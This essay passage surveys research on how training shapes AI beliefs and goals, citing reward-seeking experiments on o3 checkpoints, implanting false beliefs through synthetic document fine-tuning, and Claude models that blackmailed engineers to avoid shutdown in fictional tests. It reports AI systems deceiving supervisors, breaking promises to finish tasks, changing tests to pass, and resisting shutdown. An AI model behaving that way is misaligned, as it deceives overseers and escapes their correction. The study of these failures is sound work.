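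So experience can correct goals as well as beliefs, but somebody has to arrange the correction of a goal. Anyone who tries to cross a closed bridge will run into the barriers, whereas someone has to set up the game so that the agent gets no reward if it misses the coin. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* calls the laws of physics and logic "an omnipresent supervisor you cannot hack or escape". Human supervisors, however, can make mistakes, stop watching or be deceived. An agent that already has the wrong goal, and knows its supervisors would change it, has a reason to deceive them. Their correction may also come too late if the agent's first mistake can't be undone.

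### Whether alignment or capability generalises further

The argument's main historical example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people did not come to want this above all else, and many use contraception. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of a taste for sweet and fatty food, which guided people to a nutritious diet until they invented junk food. It concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them.

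Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that AI would go through a "sharp left turn", in which its capabilities extend far beyond the situations it trained in but its alignment does not. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution. As Byrnes summarises Pope's argument, human abilities grew so suddenly because people could pass on far more of what they learned than other animals could. Language models can already take in huge amounts of information, so we should not expect them to leap in the same way.

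Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a story instead. A minor goddess called Ev designs the first humans 100,000 years ago to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a dislike of injury, a taste for sugar and various other drives, tests them in Africa until they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control pills. People still have the drives she gave them, but they have used their intelligence to create options she never tested. They can still discover their mistaken beliefs by experiment in this new world, but nothing shows them when they have departed from what Ev wanted.

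Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humanity has not died out, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that we can't say whether Ev would be happy, because she is fictional and we could give her any of several goals that would have led to the same design. But she would certainly be *surprised*, and the makers of advanced AI might be surprised in the same way. They would have some advantages over her, since they could watch their creation while it was running and perhaps examine its thoughts.

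Pope and Beren Millidge make the opposite prediction, that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. People usually find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, is firmly against making a super-plague, even though he does not know how to make one. If an AI can learn people's preferences at all, it can learn their preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and it can ask when it is unsure.

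This proposal would turn many questions about goals into questions about facts. Suppose the courier's only final goal is to do what her dispatcher wants. If she thinks he wants a parcel left on the doorstep and he doesn't, her belief is false, and she will correct it when he complains. She could be wrong about nearly everything he wants and still improve. But this works only if she has that final goal. If she wants him to be *pleased* with her, she will behave the same way until she finds a broken parcel and can keep him pleased by hiding it. Nothing she learns about him will turn the second goal into the first.

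*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same point about an AI that wants to value whatever its trainers want it to value. Someone has to get this desire into the AI too, and it has to be strong enough to override the AI's other desires. Still, it is a smaller target than a complete list of human values, and Matthew Barnett's observation about GPT-4 is relevant here. A model that judges outcomes as well as an average person can give trainers far more feedback than they could produce themselves, including about situations they had not thought of. Bensinger replied that anyone could already phone a stranger to ask what is good, and that this does not solve any part of the alignment problem. But trainers cannot phone a stranger about each of a million training examples. Having that many judgments would help them distinguish more of the goals that look alike in training, though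 it would not help them detect the AI that makes diamonds only for the sake of pi, since that AI would give whatever answer the judge would approve.

Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends partly on how much people supervise an AI as it makes discoveries. If they take part in every step, they can give feedback on each new option. He expects this involvement to end once AI systems can generate ideas, test them and build on the results by themselves. An AI's wish to be helpful would then have to survive many changes in how it understands the world and what it can do, with nobody checking it after each one. He is pessimistic about whether it would, but not certain.

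## What experiments on AI models show about beliefs and goals

Under the training reading, training that makes an AI capable should also make its beliefs accurate but leave its final goals open. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on real models that bear on both parts of this claim.

### Good predictions without the mechanism

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's mechanics.

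Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a neural network to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then gave it a little extra training, or *fine-tuning*, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly.

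After fine-tuning the model on 10,000 more solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r² (m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them). The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

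This is not quite a case of success with false beliefs. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so ellipses were enough to predict their positions. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path around the sun, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. The network could therefore be right about everything its training tested and still have little basis for predicting forces, so it seems to have made up its answers.

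Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict the next move from a record of the game chose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to report the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The model had kept the distinctions it needed for predicting moves, as we would expect from Dalla Riva's result about selection. Models that tracked the board better also did better at new tasks that depended on the board, such as saying which colour had more pieces.

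Each of these models trained on a single task, where selection is least likely to produce an accurate world model. The experiments are a reason not to infer understanding from good predictions, but they are weaker evidence about models that train on many subjects at once.

### Guesses and convenient reasoning

Language models often state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call *hallucination*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that these errors begin as ordinary statistical mistakes, since a model that can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones will produce both. In their view, the errors persist because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Most standard tests, or *benchmarks*, give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*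 (2025) names eight widely cited benchmarks that work this way.

Suppose a model gets one mark for a right answer, loses k marks for a wrong one, and gets zero for admitting ignorance. If its probability of being right is p, guessing earns p − k(1 − p) marks on average, which is better than admitting ignorance when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Marks for a right answer | Marks for a wrong answer | Marks for "I don't know" | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
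|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

Under the first scheme, a model should guess a stranger's birthday even though it has only about one chance in 365 of being right, because, like Owens's quiz contestant, it gains nothing by staying silent. A forecaster scored by logarithmic loss has reason to say that the bridge has a 70% chance of being open, but on an ordinary benchmark she has reason to say "open" without mentioning her doubts.

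But the contestant does not believe his guess, and a model might not either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models express doubt without being asked to. They did so in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so their doubts carried some information about their errors. They were still a poor guide, since 64.0% of the answers with doubts were wrong and so were 40.2% of the answers without them. These figures don't show whether the models had false beliefs about their own reliability or had learned not to mention their doubts.

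Reinforcement learning may also affect the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained models on five tasks and then gave them goals that conflicted with what training had rewarded. Another model rated their written reasoning on a scale from fully genuine to fully motivated, where motivated reasoning is written to support a conclusion fixed in advance. The reasoning became more motivated as training went on, although no part of the reward depended on it.

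Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that we should expect this because of the incentives in training. Reinforcement learning makes whatever came before a rewarded answer more likely, which can include a bad argument for that answer. Suppose a model has been rewarded for sending vans over the north bridge, and someone then asks it for the quietest route. It may argue that the north bridge is quiet.

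Caplan's voters are irrational when their mistakes do them little harm, and this model doesn't lose reward for a bad argument if the answer still earns it. But the comparison holds only if the model believes its argument. The ratings apply to what the model wrote, which may not be what it believes, just as a press officer can write a weak defence of a decision without believing it.

### Implanting a false belief

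Researchers can also deliberately give a model false beliefs. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they describe a world in which a false claim is true, use a language model to turn the description into thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages, and train another model to predict the text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models believe such claims. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, who later used the method to study goals, the implanted claims affected tasks only indirectly related to them, held up under hostile questioning, and had internal representations close to those of real facts. The most important factors were that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference.

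The method sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may only be playing a role. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a new model for each false claim. They trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, putting the relevant claim in the prompt each time, and then gave it prompts with new claims. Each tenfold increase in the number of training claims deepened the model's belief in the new claims by about the same amount. When they also trained the model to mention less often that it was following a false claim, it seemed more convinced on other tests. But they point out that training a model to do well on one measure of belief makes the measures harder to trust.

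These results show a limit to how far reality corrects a model's beliefs, because a model can predict documents about an imaginary world better by learning what is true there. Reality still has some indirect influence. Implausible claims are presumably harder to implant because they contradict more of what the model has already learned, most of which came from people describing the real world.

A belief that survives questioning may also fail to survive observation. A model that falsely believed in a bridge might defend that belief against sceptics but give it up when a van reached the river and there was no bridge, provided the model could still learn by then.

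### Whom a model tries to please

Implanted beliefs can also help researchers study goals. Behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's goals, because an agent with a strange desire and a suitable false belief can act just like one with an ordinary desire. If researchers have implanted the belief themselves, they can infer more about the agent's goals from how it acts on that belief.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this approach to look for *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model has some concept of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, and uses its beliefs about what the grader rewards to decide what to do. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from *reward-hacking*, which is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A well-known boat-racing program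 reward-hacked by going in circles, without any concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers intended.

The study used saved stages, or *checkpoints*, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on documents saying that OpenAI's graders reward finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leaders want honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and finishing a programming task.

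| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case. Believing that the grader rewards honesty was enough to make it keep its word most of the time, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leaders did not want this. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

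The researchers had to make the grader's preference conflict with someone else's, because when earlier trials described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that adopts a coding style because the grader likes it can then look just like one that adopts it to please users.

They also tested matters of style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law, at four checkpoints and on fourteen sets of tasks. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the results changed much less from one checkpoint to the next. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, we would expect them to respond more to every party's preferences.

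Further evidence came from two models that had learned to cheat by changing the tests for their code. On one style choice, the gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another openly available model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

The main result comes from one training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had cautioned that a negative result could mean either that a model is not seeking reward or that the documents did not work on it. They had needed many attempts to get their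 own documents right. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model more sensitive to its grader, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Suppose an employer grades drivers on delivering medicine on Monday, moving furniture on Tuesday and carrying passengers on Wednesday, and keeps those with the best marks. A driver who wants good marks will do well on all three days, while one who cares only about delivering medicine will probably do badly on Tuesday.

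*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, suppose trainers have enough computing for 1,000 practice runs. If every run uses the same environment, a habit that works only there has 1,000 chances of reinforcement. If the runs are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them has ten chances, while a strategy that works in all of them still has 1,000.

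*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training will make it dominant. The variety needed grows with that initial rarity, following an approximate power law. With an exponent of one, for example, training would have to be ten times as varied if reward-seeking started out ten times rarer.

Careful arithmetic works in many environments too, so variety does not favour reward-seeking in particular. Much of what it favours may be ordinary skill. What happens to any one trait depends on how it is related to reward, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait does not change as it passes from one round to the next, the change in its average level is

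Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the level of the trait in an attempt, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and a bar marks an average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to get more reinforcement.

Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%, and training reinforces each attempt in proportion to its success. The covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding is 0.05. Dividing that by the average success rate of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader rises from 50% to 60%. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often, the share would stay the same.

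The study tested the equation by training a model on school mathematics problems and tracking features of its internal activity. The equation accurately described how the features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted whether it would rise or fall, but not by how much. The equation does not require a trait to cause success, so a useless trait can spread if it tends to occur alongside a useful one.

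### Unconstrained and wrongly constrained goals

A developer can fail to get the intended goal in two ways. Training may leave the goal *unconstrained*, because several goals earn the same reward and something else determines which one the model acquires. Or the goal may be *wrongly constrained*, because training favours one the developer did not intend. In the Price equation, the covariance between an unwanted goal and reward is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

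| | Unconstrained | Wrongly constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the unwanted goal | Same as for the intended goal | Higher than for the intended goal |
| Repeating the training from different starting points | Gives different goals | Tends to give the same unwanted goal |
| More training of the same kind | Does not favour the intended goal | Makes the unwanted goal more likely |
| What could help | Situations or documents that separate the goals | Changing what earns reward |

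Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give a clear example of an unconstrained goal. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about a *model spec*, a developer's account of how its model should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which spec the documents had described, because the alignment training was consistent with both sets of values.

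The o3 results look more like a wrongly constrained goal, since the model moved towards the grader as training continued. But that direction fits more than one goal. The employer's varied jobs favour a driver who wants good marks, and also one who wants to do whatever the employer intends. The two would act differently only where the employer's marks are faulty, as when the courier could keep her dispatcher pleased by hiding a broken parcel. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally. According to the paper, it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because better training methods could let an aligned model score almost as well. Training may therefore rule out most goals and favour an unwanted group of them, without determining which goal in that group a model acquires.

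Developers can also narrow a model's goals toward the ones they want. Anthropic found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of preventing this in the company's Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution cut the misbehaviour to less than a third of its earlier level, even though this material was unrelated to the test. The constitution sets out how the model should act and why.

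Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses reduced blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3%. This makes sense if the good responses alone didn't determine the model's goal. Refusing to blackmail someone fits many goals, including a wish to pass the test, and explaining why blackmail is wrong fits fewer of them. But a reward-seeking model could also learn to supply the explanation. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that one kind of alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

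Reinforcement learning can also help when it rewards the right traits. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. One small OpenAI model improved in subjects that its training had not covered and on general tests of alignment. The results for other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

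Variety therefore seems to affect goals somewhat as it affects beliefs, by removing those that work only in a few situations. Feeding and laying eggs both depend on how salty the water really is, so a frog's perception will tend to be accurate if it serves enough tasks like these. The driver's jobs, however, have in common that someone marks them, so a goal that serves all of them may be to get good marks.

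Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their test can't distinguish the two. Bensinger's AI that makes diamonds only so that it can calculate digits of pi might therefore be classified as reward-seeking. If varied training produces many such models, it constrains their instrumental goals but not their final goals. The difference would show when no grader was present, or when the grader could no longer affect anything the model cared about. A model that had pleased its grader only to protect some other goal would then have no reason to continue.
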